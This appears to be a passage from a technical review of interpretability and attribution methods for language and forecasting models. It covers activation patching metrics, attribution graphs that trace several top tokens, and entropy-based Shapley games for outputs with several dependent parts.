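A negative score means other plausible tokens would have made the response more likely. In one example, a small Llama model gave a confused answer to a question about a space probe, and part of the word "Passage" in the prompt had a negative score. Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer. Shilpika and colleagues also measure the entropy of each prompt token given its context, and suggest that high entropy with a score near zero is a sign of incomplete training. They tested eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts, which illustrates these uses but does not establish how reliable they are.

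### Probability, logit difference or divergence

Researchers who study the inside of a model face the same choice of what to measure. In activation patching, they copy an internal activation from one run of the model into another and record the effect on the output. Yan and colleagues used this method to rank the layers responsible for changes in film recommendations. The choice of divergence mattered little there, since seven to nine of the top ten layers stayed the same when total variation or a symmetric KL divergence replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

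The choice between a probability and a logit difference can matter more. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used both to locate where GPT-2-XL recalls facts about a subject, such as a person. It reports a ratio for how strongly the effects concentrate on the last token of the subject's name. The ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference when the two runs differed by a replaced token, and 1.74 and 0.77 when they differed by added noise.

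Probability can also miss components that count against an answer, because a token's probability can barely fall once it is near zero, while its logit can still fall a lot. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) cites this as a reason to use logits when studying how models answer multiple-choice questions. It also lists advantages of probabilities, which can be compared across models and distinguish a change in the chosen tokens from a shift in the logits of the whole vocabulary.

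*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends trying several measures and relying most on the logit difference when they disagree. It considers KL divergence a good choice for comparing the full output rather than performance on a specific task. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) supports this in a related setting, where layers are patched between a smaller "student" model and its "teacher". Choosing layers by the KL divergence between the two models' outputs gave more consistent results than choosing by perplexity, a measure based on the likelihood of the correct text, although the two measures gave similar results on classification tasks. Both worked much better than comparing the models' last layers by cosine similarity.

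### Several top tokens in attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces a prediction back through a model's internal components. *Circuit Tracing* builds such graphs after replacing parts of the model with components that are easier to interpret. The target can be a single fixed logit, as in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026). *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) instead gives a separate node to each token in the smallest set that covers 95 per cent of the next-token probability, up to a limit of ten tokens. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the documentation of an open-source tool, lists both limits as defaults.

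Separate nodes explain classes individually, but only the leading ones. The 95 per cent rule usually selects fewer than ten tokens, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. But if 100 tokens are equally likely, ten of them cover only a tenth of the probability. A list based on the final prediction also leaves out any token that the input has made unlikely, even if that token lost the most probability.

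*ADAG* (2026) sums the logits of the top tokens before tracing them, which reduces several outputs to one number, so opposite effects can cancel. In the running example, the logits change by −0.92, 0 and +0.92 when there is no common shift. Their sum stays the same, although the most probable class changes from A to C.

A graph tested only on the top tokens can also look more complete than it is. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a model's network, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the most probable part of the output distribution. A graph could therefore pass a test on the top tokens while leaving out much of the computation behind the rest of the distribution.

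### Outputs with several parts

A language model's complete answer is a sequence of tokens, and a weather forecast may cover several hours. Treating every possible sequence as a class quickly becomes impossible. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens. Explaining each part separately keeps the number of classes manageable but can miss how the parts depend on each other.

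Suppose a model predicts whether it will rain in the morning and in the afternoon, and a feature changes its forecast as follows:

| Morning, afternoon | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, rain | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Rain, dry | 0.25 | 0 |
| Dry, rain | 0.25 | 0 |
| Dry, dry | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The chance of rain is 0.5 in the morning and 0.5 in the afternoon, with or without the feature. Explaining the two parts separately therefore gives the feature a score of zero for both, whether the method uses class probabilities, divergences or switches. But with the feature, anyone who knows the morning's weather also knows the afternoon's. Treating the four combinations as classes would reveal this change, with scores of +0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and +0.25, so the failure comes from splitting the output into parts. Biccari and colleagues' theorem rules out mixing the scores of separate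 outputs, but it does not specify what counts as an output.

Koenen and colleagues address this with three kinds of Shapley game based on entropy, for outputs $Y_1, \dots, Y_T$ in a fixed order:

- The marginal games explain the uncertainty in each part on its own, $H(Y_t)$.
- The sequential games explain the uncertainty that remains in each part once the earlier parts are known, $H(Y_t \mid Y_1, \dots, Y_{t-1})$.
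- The joint game explains the uncertainty in the whole output, $H(Y_1, \dots, Y_T)$.

By the chain rule of entropy, the sequential entropies add up to the joint entropy. Shapley values are additive, so a feature's sequential scores also add up to its joint score. Total correlation measures the dependence between parts. It is the sum of the marginal entropies minus the joint entropy, so a feature's score for dependence is the sum of its marginal scores minus its joint score. In the rain example, each part's entropy stays at 0.693 nats while the joint entropy falls from 1.386 to 0.693, so the total correlation rises from 0 to 0.693.

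Koenen and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an artificial forecast that has four parts and four features. One feature affects only the average forecast, one the variance, one both variance and correlation, and the fourth, $x_4$, only the correlation between parts. In the instance they explain, this correlation is about 0.92. $x_4$ scores zero in every marginal game, but its negative scores dominate in the sequential games, because knowing the earlier parts makes the later ones much easier to predict. For two normally distributed parts, a correlation of 0.92 lowers the joint entropy by $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - 0.92^2) = 0.94$ nats without changing the variance of either.

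In a forecast of bike rentals for eight two-hour blocks on a weekend day, the morning temperature made the whole forecast less uncertain but strengthened the dependence between blocks. On electricity data, Koenen and colleagues compared two forecasting models, DeepAR and Chronos, with almost the same average error (0.127 and 0.13). Dependence accounted for a much larger share of the attributions for Chronos, but the exact share is uncertain because two ways of estimating entropy from samples gave substantially different results for that model.

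The sequential games suit language models, which output a distribution for each token given the earlier ones. Averaging the entropy of these distributions over sampled answers would give the sequential payoffs without listing every possible answer. Koenen and colleagues have not tested this on text, and they note that the work of exact calculation grows exponentially with both the number of features and the length of the output. Entropy leaves out the direction of an effect. The feature that changes only the average forecast scores zero in all three kinds of game. In the rain example, every entropy would be the same if the feature made the afternoon always differ from the morning instead of always matching it.
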